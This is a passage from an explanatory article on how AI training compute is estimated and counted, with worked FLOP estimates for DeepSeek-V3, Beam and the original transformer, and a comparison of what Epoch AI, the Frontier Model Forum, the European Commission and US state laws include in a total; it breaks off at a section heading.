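DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to try both methods on its pretraining:

| Input | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Chip time for pretraining | 2.664 million hours |

Counting gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.

For the hardware method, the peak speed has to come from elsewhere. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the reported chip time would be enough for

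2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek doesn't report utilization, so the calculation can't be completed without assuming a value. It can, however, run in reverse. Dividing the count by the most that the chips could have done shows what utilization the run must have had:

| Operations counted | Total FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
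|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 3.29 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| Zhao and colleagues' count, with attention | 3.70 × 10^24 | 39% | 20% |
| 6 × all parameters (a mistake) | 5.96 × 10^25 | 628% | 314% |

The figures of 35 and 39 percent are in the normal range, so the reported parameters, tokens and chip-hours are consistent. The last row shows that the check can catch the mistake of using all 671 billion parameters, because the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed, which is impossible.

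During training, DeepSeek-V3 had an extra module that predicted one more token ahead. The 37 billion parameters don't seem to include this module, which would add about 4 percent to the estimate, based on its published dimensions. The reported chip time may also be incomplete. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. The total may therefore have been calculated from a typical speed, in which case it would leave out time lost to interruptions.

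Without the token count, an estimator would have had to assume a utilization. Assuming the typical 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak gives 2.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes both counts. An estimator who read that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit numbers might use the 8-bit peak instead. That would give 5.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and even the low end is 1.7 times the simple count.

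### Beam, with a reported utilization

Beam allows a fuller comparison, because Reflection published its utilization too. With 22.65 billion active parameters, leaving out the input table, and 23.8 trillion tokens, counting gives

6 × (22.65 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.

Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Besides utilization, it reports "goodput", the share of the total time that the run spent on steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went on failures, restarts and work that the chips had to repeat. Goodput was 77 percent and average utilization 18 percent, so the hardware method gives

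21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × 6,144 chips × (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.77 × 0.18 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two results differ by 12 percent. Part of the gap may come from 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. If the 77 percent applies only to the remaining 20.2 days, the hardware estimate falls to 3.3 × 10^24, within about 3 percent of the count.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Reflection calculated its utilization by assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token, as the counting method does. An error in that figure would affect both results equally. The agreement does show that the reported tokens, chips, days and speeds are consistent with each other.

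An estimate based only on the number of chips and the length of the run would have been too high. Assuming 30 to 50 percent utilization for the full 21.9 days gives 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 to 4 times the count. Chip-hours alone would be even more misleading. Beam took 3.2 million chip-hours on chips with more than twice the peak speed of DeepSeek's, yet the two models used about the same training compute.

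### Why Epoch AI prefers counting

Epoch AI recommends counting operations whenever a developer discloses enough information, because utilization is hard for outsiders to guess. It says estimators should ideally use both methods and compare the results. When it did this for a few models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

This agreement is good for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude between models. But the sample was small, and the guide dates from around the start of 2022, before 8-bit training and very large mixture-of-experts models became common. DeepSeek-V3 stays within a factor of 1.7 if the estimator uses the 16-bit peak, but Beam falls well outside that range unless the estimator knows the actual utilization. The factor of 1.7 is therefore a fair guide for older models, but probably too optimistic for a recent model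 whose developer reports only its chips and training time.

Counting requires knowing the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Companies that keep their models' designs secret often disclose neither. Outsiders can then use only the less exact method, and their best evidence may be news reports about a data centre.

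## Why was a shared estimation reference thought necessary?

In the early 2020s, most research papers didn't report how much compute was used to train their models, so readers who wanted the figure had to estimate it. In response, researchers at Epoch AI published their guide to estimating training compute in January 2022. In 2023 they also asked authors to report the figure, in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

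### What papers left out

In a small survey for the opinion piece, Epoch AI's researchers looked at the papers that had won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences: ICLR 2021, AAAI-21 and NeurIPS 2021. None of the papers stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as the number of FLOP used in training.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The piece doesn't give the number of papers or how many of them involved training a model of any size, and a prize-winning paper may be theoretical and involve no training. The standard was also strict, because Epoch AI's researchers didn't accept hardware and training time as a substitute for reporting compute. According to a footnote, NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute but in practice typically required only the hardware and training setup. Some of the papers may therefore have contained useful information about compute,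 but none gave a total.

A larger study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. In 2020, about 30 percent of the papers named an identifiable GPU model, and about 15 percent also gave the number of chips. By 2025, those shares had risen to 57 and 49 percent.

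Knowing which chips a team used, and how many, is not enough, because eight chips could have run for an hour or for three months. Chen and colleagues checked 240 of the papers that mentioned GPUs to see whether they indicated how much work the chips had done, such as by giving running time, number of runs or tokens, and 92 of them did. But these papers reported different things, which the researchers generally couldn't convert to a common unit without further assumptions. Instead of trying to measure consumption, they ranked papers by the peak speed of the largest set of chips that each one named. If the sample is typical, perhaps one paper in five offers even a partial basis for an estimate.

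In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that only 16.5 percent of about 6,500 papers on foundation models (large models that other people adapt to many uses) gave the number of GPUs. That figure is too low because they used a language model to read the papers, and it missed some of the numbers. In 312 papers that people also checked by hand, the model found the number in 116 and the people found it in 172. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true share is about a quarter.

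Hao and colleagues also asked first authors how many GPUs they had used. For the 140 papers where the answer could be compared with the text, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, and 15 percent had used fewer. Some respondents explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments that were not in the paper. So a paper's description of its hardware can be incomplete.

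### Units that don't convert

When authors did describe their compute, they often used GPU-days, which mean little unless the chip's speed is known. In Epoch AI's data on chips used in a sample of 35 publications, average peak speed with 32-bit numbers rose from 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2012 to 6.47 × 10^13 in 2021. At equal utilization, a GPU-day in 2021 provided about 41 times as much compute as one in 2012.

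Epoch AI compiled these averages because authors surprisingly often didn't name the chip they had used, so estimators had to assume a typical one for the year. The number format adds another uncertainty, because in 2021 the average peak performance was 5.7 times as high with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. The guide recommends assuming that academic researchers used their software's default settings, partly because Epoch AI's researchers had asked a couple of PhD students, most of whom hadn't tried to optimise their training.

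Published operation counts could also mislead, because software tools counted multiply-adds differently. Hobbhahn found that three common packages, fvcore, ptflops and pthflops, appeared to count each multiply-add as one operation, while Nvidia's profiler counted it as two. Two researchers could run the same network, report their software's output accurately, and publish totals that differed by a factor of two.

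### Why authors couldn't just measure it

In 2021, Hobbhahn tried to count the operations used in training automatically, as the training ran. The profilers built into PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks, seemed to leave out the backward pass, which is about two thirds of the arithmetic.

Nvidia's profiler included the backward pass, but it counted some operations more than once and recorded others as zero. Hobbhahn removed the repeated counts but couldn't restore the missing operations. The profiler's count per image also changed with batch size, although the network does the same arithmetic for each image. Even without the repeated counts, the networks MobileNet and EfficientNet appeared to run at less than 4 percent of the chip's peak speed. Hobbhahn thought the profiler had probably miscounted one type of layer.

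He had never measured FLOP before and warned that he might have made mistakes. He also tested only image networks on one type of chip, so his results are weak evidence about profilers in 2026. But they explain why Epoch AI recommended calculating compute by hand. *Please Report Your Compute* also asked the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX to build in an automatic, consistent counter, which would have made much of the guide unnecessary.

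### How good are the reasons for reporting?

The best reason to publish a FLOP total is that it lets people compare models. If a new image classifier beats an old one, the improvement may come from a better method or from more training, and nobody can separate the two without knowing the compute used for each model. The opinion piece cites a study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that used a set of compute estimates to separate these effects for image classifiers. A list of chips must be converted into operations before it can be used for this comparison.

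The precision needed in compute estimates depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's researchers put the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP and GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25. An error of a factor of two is too small to see on a chart that covers both, but it could account for the entire difference in training compute between two models from the same year that compete on the same test.

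Reproducibility is a good reason to report compute, but it gives little support for choosing FLOP as the measure. Someone repeating an experiment needs to know which chips to rent, how much memory they need and how long the job will take, and they can't read any of this directly from a total number of operations. Repeating the research may also mean repeating the trial runs, but the opinion piece recommends reporting only the final run, though it concedes that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous.

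The piece also argues that reporting would show who has the resources to train large models. Hardware descriptions already show some of this. Chen and colleagues found that, from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability, but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. Total compute would also reflect how long people used their chips. It wouldn't show who owned them, so the piece also asks authors to name their computing provider.

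Two of the other reasons are weaker. Epoch AI's researchers hoped that more reporting would help map how performance depends on compute, and that people could then extrapolate to guess when new abilities and risks might appear. But published models differ in their data and training recipes, so the most reliable scaling laws come from controlled experiments, and the researchers who run those already know their own compute. Predicting a specific new ability from a scaling law is much less certain, and Epoch AI's researchers promised only "to venture guesses".

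Regulation is the reason that has grown most in importance since 2023. The piece suggested special reviews for models above a compute threshold, and the EU's AI Act now uses such thresholds. A shared method matters a great deal here, because a developer could halve its total and stay below a threshold by counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. However, a norm for conference papers was unlikely to supply the numbers regulators need most, because the companies with the largest models don't have to publish papers about them. The piece's own figure for GPT-4 was an outside estimate.

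### One model with four totals

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, shows why a published FLOP figure isn't always enough. It reports 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for its larger model, which comes from the hardware:

8 chips × 3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

This calculation uses a speed close to the peak of the chip, an Nvidia P100, so the total is nearer to the most computation the chips could have done in that time than to what they actually did.

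Epoch AI's guide uses the same model as its example of counting operations and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a third as much. Most of the gap comes from utilization, but part of it is a mistake in the guide. The model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, and each of its 16 attention heads takes in the whole list and produces shorter lists of 64. The guide enters 64 for the input as well. With the correct input width, the guide's own formula gives, for one attention sublayer and one token,

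2 × 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) ≈ 8.5 million FLOP,

where the guide has 2.6 million. The three terms cover preparing the shorter lists, comparing tokens in a sequence of 20, and combining the heads' results.

The rest of the sum stays the same. The right-hand column below is a recalculation with the guide's formula, not a published result.

| Part of the model | FLOP per token, as in the guide | FLOP per token, with input width 1,024 |
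|---|---|---|
| 18 attention sublayers | 46 million | 152 million |
| 12 fully connected sublayers | 201 million | 201 million |
| Output layer | 61 million | 61 million |
| Whole forward pass | 309 million | 415 million |
| **Training total** | **7.0 × 10^18 FLOP** | **9.3 × 10^18 FLOP** |

The total multiplies the forward pass by three, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches. To reconcile the corrected count with the figure in the 2017 paper, the chips must have averaged

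(9.3 × 10^18) / (2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 41 percent

of the assumed speed, which is an ordinary utilization.

The guide recommends checking an operation count against a hardware estimate, but that check would not have exposed this mistake. The guide's default utilization of 30 percent for large language models gives 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which almost exactly matches the wrong count, while its default of 40 percent for other networks gives 9.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which almost exactly matches the corrected one. An estimator could have confirmed either count by choosing the matching default, so the check can catch gross errors but not one of 25 percent.

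OpenAI's *AI and Compute* gives a fourth total for the transformer, about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. That is a third of the 2017 paper's figure, so OpenAI may have applied its usual 33 percent utilization to the same chip time. The highest of the four totals is 3.3 times the lowest, even though the model is well documented and its developers tried to report their compute.

The documentation for Epoch AI's database repeats the example, including the wrong width, and adds a count of the model's parameters. Two errors in this count nearly cancel, so the result of about 215 million seems to confirm the method by coming close to the 213 million given in the 2017 paper. Using 64 instead of 1,024 leaves out about 53 million attention parameters. The documentation also counts three separate vocabulary tables of 31 million parameters each, although the model uses one table for all three purposes, which overcounts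 by 61 million. Correcting both errors gives about 207 million, which is still close.

### What the guide settled

The guide made FLOP the unit, counted a multiply-add as two operations, counted the backward pass as twice the compute of the forward pass, and offered default utilization rates. It included pretraining and fine-tuning of the final model but excluded earlier trial versions. Few of these choices were new. In 2018, OpenAI had already multiplied forward-pass compute by three and assumed 33 percent utilization. The guide's contribution was to collect the choices in one place, with formulas for common types of layer and a calculator, so that two people working from the same paper would be more likely to get the same answer. For some choices, agreement matters more than which option is chosen. For example, counting a multiply-add as one operation would work just as well if everyone,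 including chip makers, did it.

The guide is imprecise in several places. The main text multiplies the forward pass by 3, but the formulas in an appendix on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, multiply it by 3.5 without explaining why. The 3.5 probably comes from the appendix on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. That appendix counts 5 FLOP per parameter for the backward pass instead of 4, which makes it 2.5 times the forward pass. The 3.5 looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. It raises an estimate by 17 percent, and the guide doesn't use it in its own worked example of a recurrent network.

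That example has a much larger error. It gives a total of 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP for a network that analyses sequences of images with a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent one. The total includes the mistake in the convolutional layer described earlier, where the guide squares the wrong dimensions. Correcting that mistake reduces the total to about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 700 times less, and the recurrent layer then accounts for most of the compute instead of the convolutional one.

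Even the factor of 3 is a simplification, because it assumes the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A more detailed table in the guide puts that ratio anywhere from one to three. It is lowest for a network's first layer and highest for small batches, where the program adjusts the weights so often that the adjustments themselves take noticeable arithmetic. The factor of 3 suits modern language models well because they have many layers and very large batches, but it may suit a small experimental network less well.

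The guide's table of layers omits mixture-of-experts models, but the database's documentation covers them with an instruction to count only the active experts. A shared reference needs updates like this. It also needs corrections, because people who follow a worked example will repeat any mistakes in it.

### Who adopted the conventions

The conventions have spread furthest through Epoch AI's own database. It follows the main ones in the guide, and its documentation adds some rules. For example, some older programs used whole numbers instead of floating-point ones, and the database records those operations without converting them.

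Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's database, and Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual collection of AI statistics, also takes its training compute figures from Epoch AI. The same number appearing in all three places is therefore still only one estimate.

Other researchers use parts of the system. Chen and colleagues took many of their chip speeds from Epoch AI's hardware data. The *Hugging Carbon* study of publicly shared models and the European Commission's guidelines both use six FLOP per parameter per token, a rule that counts multiply-adds and the backward pass the same way the guide does. But Kaplan and colleagues had published that rule two years before the guide, so language model researchers would probably have settled on it anyway. The guide likely made more difference to estimates for image models, older systems and papers that report only chip time.

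### What conferences require now

Most of the people who adopted the conventions estimate compute for other people's models. The conferences could require authors to estimate compute for their own models, but they ask for something else. The table uses each organisation's own rules where possible, and a comparison by Hao and colleagues for ICML, ICLR and COLM.

| Conference | What it asks authors to report | Which experiments |
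|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Type of chips, memory, running time and amount of compute | Each run and the total, plus whether the whole project needed more |
| ICML | Amount of compute and type of hardware | Those in the paper |
| ICLR, COLM | Nothing, though authors may mention compute in a statement on reproducibility | – |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | Parameters, total budget (such as GPU-hours) and hardware | All, including those before the final runs |
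| CVPR 2026 | Hardware, with compute optional | Main result and total development, both optional |

None of the listed requirements makes authors report a FLOP total. NeurIPS asks for "the amount of compute" in the checklist that authors reproduce at the end of their papers, but it doesn't name a unit. *Beyond Token Representations* (2026), a paper on analysing video, answers "Yes" and refers readers to its experiments section. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) answers "No" and explains that it does not yet account for compute, running time or cost in detail. NeurIPS allows such answers, and told reviewers for its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets that answering "no" to some of the checklist's questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

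ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the ACL family of conferences, is somewhat stricter. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, but the organisers reject papers without review if authors systematically give neither the information nor a justification. The checklist has also become more demanding. In the 2021 version, the *Reproducibility Checklist*, NAACL asked for the average running time or estimated energy cost of each model, and ACL Rolling Review now asks for the budget of the whole project.

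This rule differs from Epoch AI's convention in scope as well as unit. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to count every experiment, while Epoch AI's main measure covers only the final model. A reader who converted the GPU-hours to FLOP and compared the result with Epoch AI's database would therefore overestimate the model's training compute. The rules differ because the conferences want readers to know what it would take to repeat the research, and for that purpose the failed runs and the type of chip matter more than a total in FLOP.

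The most ambitious attempt so far is a compute form that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, introduced as a pilot for 2026. Every author had to submit it, but the only compulsory parts were the hardware section and a final verification, which took about five minutes. The organisers offered awards to encourage authors to fill in the rest. They kept the forms from reviewers and promised that the answers would not affect acceptance and that they would publish only anonymised, aggregated results. These promises probably made authors more willing to answer honestly. But because the published results are aggregated, readers can use them to see how much compute the field uses, not how much was used to train a particular model.

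Conferences can enforce disclosure. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* require every paper to include a statement on its authors' use of language models, and the organisers will reject any paper without one. Hao and colleagues report that conferences with compulsory questions about compute tend to have higher reporting rates, but they compared only eight conferences, which differ in many other ways.

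## Which computation belongs in the reported total?

Developers train a model in several stages, use other models to write and grade its training text, and abandon some runs along the way. Anyone who reports a total has to decide which of this computation to include, so two people can count accurately and still publish very different totals.

Epoch AI's guide counts the operations that trained the "final version of the system", which leaves many cases open. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, settles some of them in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Governments need a more exact answer because they attach legal duties to compute thresholds, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed list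 of what to count.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the later stages made little difference. But the article estimates that compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

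The European Commission counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining begins, even after release, as development of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the EU's threshold through later updates.

The documentation for Epoch AI's database puts fine-tuning in a separate column, but Epoch AI's 2025 article says the organization adds pretraining and post-training together. Anyone comparing recent models in the database should check what each figure includes.

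Whether to count the compute a model uses to write text during reinforcement learning is less settled. A model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to write a token and 6N to learn from one, so writing takes a quarter of this stage's compute if the model learns from every token it writes. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, the model uses 20N FLOP on writing for every 6N on learning, so writing takes 77 percent.

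None of these definitions specifically mentions that text. The European Commission's general rule probably covers it, because providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. But that rule applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is debatable whether writing the answers contributes directly to those updates.

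A separate reward model often scores the answers. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the reward model but don't specify whether to count the compute used to run it.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Epoch AI says that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget, but calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI leaves this kind of compute out of its own estimates, and the Forum's brief doesn't discuss it.

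The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data is private, including compute spent on text the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer counts the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This rule is practical, but it means that generating the same text can add to one model's total and not to another's, depending on whether anyone has published it.

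What counts as data can also be unclear. For example, Kimi K2's developers used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers use compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student on them. Training the teacher can take by far the most. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Including BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total more than 30 times as large.

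The guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from a student's total. A good argument for this is that a company with one teacher and five students would otherwise report the same training run six times. But much of a student's ability can then come from compute that isn't in its total. The guidelines don't directly address the compute used to run the teacher, although the rule on private synthetic data suggests that it counts.

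Lawyers have read these rules differently. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, takes the guidelines to mean that a distilled model's total includes the FLOP used to create the original, so a small version of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. But under the guidelines' annex, providers need not count the training of parent models. The small version could still be general-purpose if the same company makes both, because the Commission may treat it as part of the original model's lifecycle. It would then have the original's legal status, but its total would not include the original's compute.

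### Reused base models

Many developers start from an existing model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP if pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24. Including the base model's pretraining brings the total to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, six times as much as the reinforcement learning alone.

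Epoch AI's database counts a base model's training compute in the total for any model built from it. The European Commission does too, and it also counts the compute used to train any models whose weights the developer merges or averages. The Frontier Model Forum adds up the compute for the parts of a combined model if the developer trained them further as one model. If a product only uses several models side by side, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter, each model has its own total.

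Including the base model's training compute gives a fairer comparison between models, because R1-Zero couldn't have learned to reason from its small amount of reinforcement learning alone. The smaller total, which leaves out the base model, better shows how much compute a second developer used.

### Failed runs and experiments

Epoch AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission all leave out failed runs. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from discarded versions. The Commission similarly excludes experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something, but it would count an experimental model's training if the developer averaged that model's weights into the final model.

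This makes sense for comparing models, but it hides much of what it takes to develop one, as with GPT-5.

### Low precision and recomputation

Number formats cause little dispute. Epoch AI, the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum argues that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, and it also counts integer operations. Adjusting the total for precision would require an agreed way to convert between formats, and none exists.

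Counting 16-bit and 8-bit operations equally makes the total a less precise guide to the hardware needed to reach it. At 40 percent utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 million with 8-bit numbers.

The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission also exclude recomputation, so estimates from chip time have to use model utilization. The Forum describes a simpler version of the hardware method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilization. At typical utilization, the result is two to three times too high, but it is still useful for screening out runs that couldn't have reached a threshold even at peak speed.

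The table compares these boundaries with the one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models.

| Computation | Epoch AI | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, for 10^25 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Separate column, or added in | Not stated | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted as post-training | Not stated | Counted | Counted |
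| Text written during reinforcement learning | Not stated | Not stated | Probably counted | Not stated |
| Generating synthetic data | Left out | Not stated | Counted if private | Not stated |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not stated | Left out | Not stated |
| Reused base model | Counted | Counted if trained further as one model | Counted | Counted |
| Failed runs | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not stated |
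| Low-precision operations | Counted equally | Counted equally | Counted equally | No adjustment |

### The EU's threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

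A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out the duties while the Commission decides. The guidelines say that safety measures don't justify an exemption, because they reduce a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users.

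Providers should estimate the total before the main pretraining run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total during training and after release.

The European Commission describes the same two methods as Epoch AI's guide, but lets providers use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Providers should also document their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent limit applies only to deliberate simplifications, such as ignoring the router in a mixture-of-experts model, rather than to all the uncertainty in an estimate.

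A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. The ratio has a simple meaning for ordinary language models. Training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP and further training on M tokens takes 6NM, so

6NM / 6ND = M / D.

The number of parameters cancels out, so to reach the limit the company would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer, or about 4.9 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took one fifth of the original compute, so another company carrying it out would have stayed below the limit.

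A company that can't find out or estimate the original total instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test and said the test was mainly meant for the future.

All of this is the Commission's interpretation. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

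### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the amendment left the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold, the notification procedure and the documentation requirements unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

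CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal did not raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). The number of models affected is growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a type of secondary legislation. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

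### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the 10^26 figure into US policy by requiring developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more computation than that. Epoch AI says that the order covered pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same figure to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration withdrew that rule too.

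The main US compute thresholds are now in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. Under both laws, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that cross the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

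SB 53 doesn't list what to include and exclude, as the Commission does, so a developer near 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, treated distillation differently. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, so no one had to decide how much of the teacher model's training compute to add.

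### One project on both sides of 10^25

A hypothetical example shows how much the reported total can depend on which computation is counted. A company uses a teacher model with 200 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, and keeps the best 1 trillion. It then pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, including the 1 trillion synthetic tokens, which it keeps private. Afterwards, it fine-tunes the model on 100 billion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 2 trillion tokens, and the company trains it on half of them.

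The totals below are in units of 10^24 FLOP and count six FLOP per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token. The figure for failed runs is an assumption.

| Part of the project | Compute | Epoch AI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.40 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, learning from text | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
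| Reinforcement learning, writing text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 18.00 | – | – |
| Failed runs | 3.00 | – | – |
| **Total** | **32.46** | **9.46** | **11.46** |

The model used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's definition, which is below the EU's threshold, but 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's definition, under which it is presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI doesn't say whether it counts the computation used to generate text during reinforcement learning, but excluding it would only lower Epoch AI's total to 9.1 × 10^24.

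Small details of the rules determine whether the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission counted only the synthetic text that the company kept, the total would be 9.86 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could also get below it by publishing the synthetic data, which would remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from the count without changing the model.

The 30 percent margin adds further uncertainty. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP before training would be acceptable, because the actual total is only 27 percent higher. The company would then have to notice during training that its estimate was too low.

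### What regulators learn and what the public learns

When a model crosses the EU's threshold, its provider must give the Commission the estimated total to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must record their training compute and training time, and give the record to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-source developers are exempt from this record-keeping unless their model poses systemic risk.

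The public gets much less. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their compute, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect the documentation. Providers must also publish a separate summary of their training data. Even companies that build on a model have no automatic right to its total. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act includes training compute in the information for regulators, but not in the information for those companies. They may need the figure to apply the one-third rule, which is probably why the Commission provided a fallback.

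In California, large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a frontier model. None of these documents has to include a FLOP figure. New York's law also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A developer can say which side of a threshold a model is on without giving a total, as Anthropic has done for models under 10^26 FLOP.

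Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers when those discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

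### Are thresholds worth the disputes?

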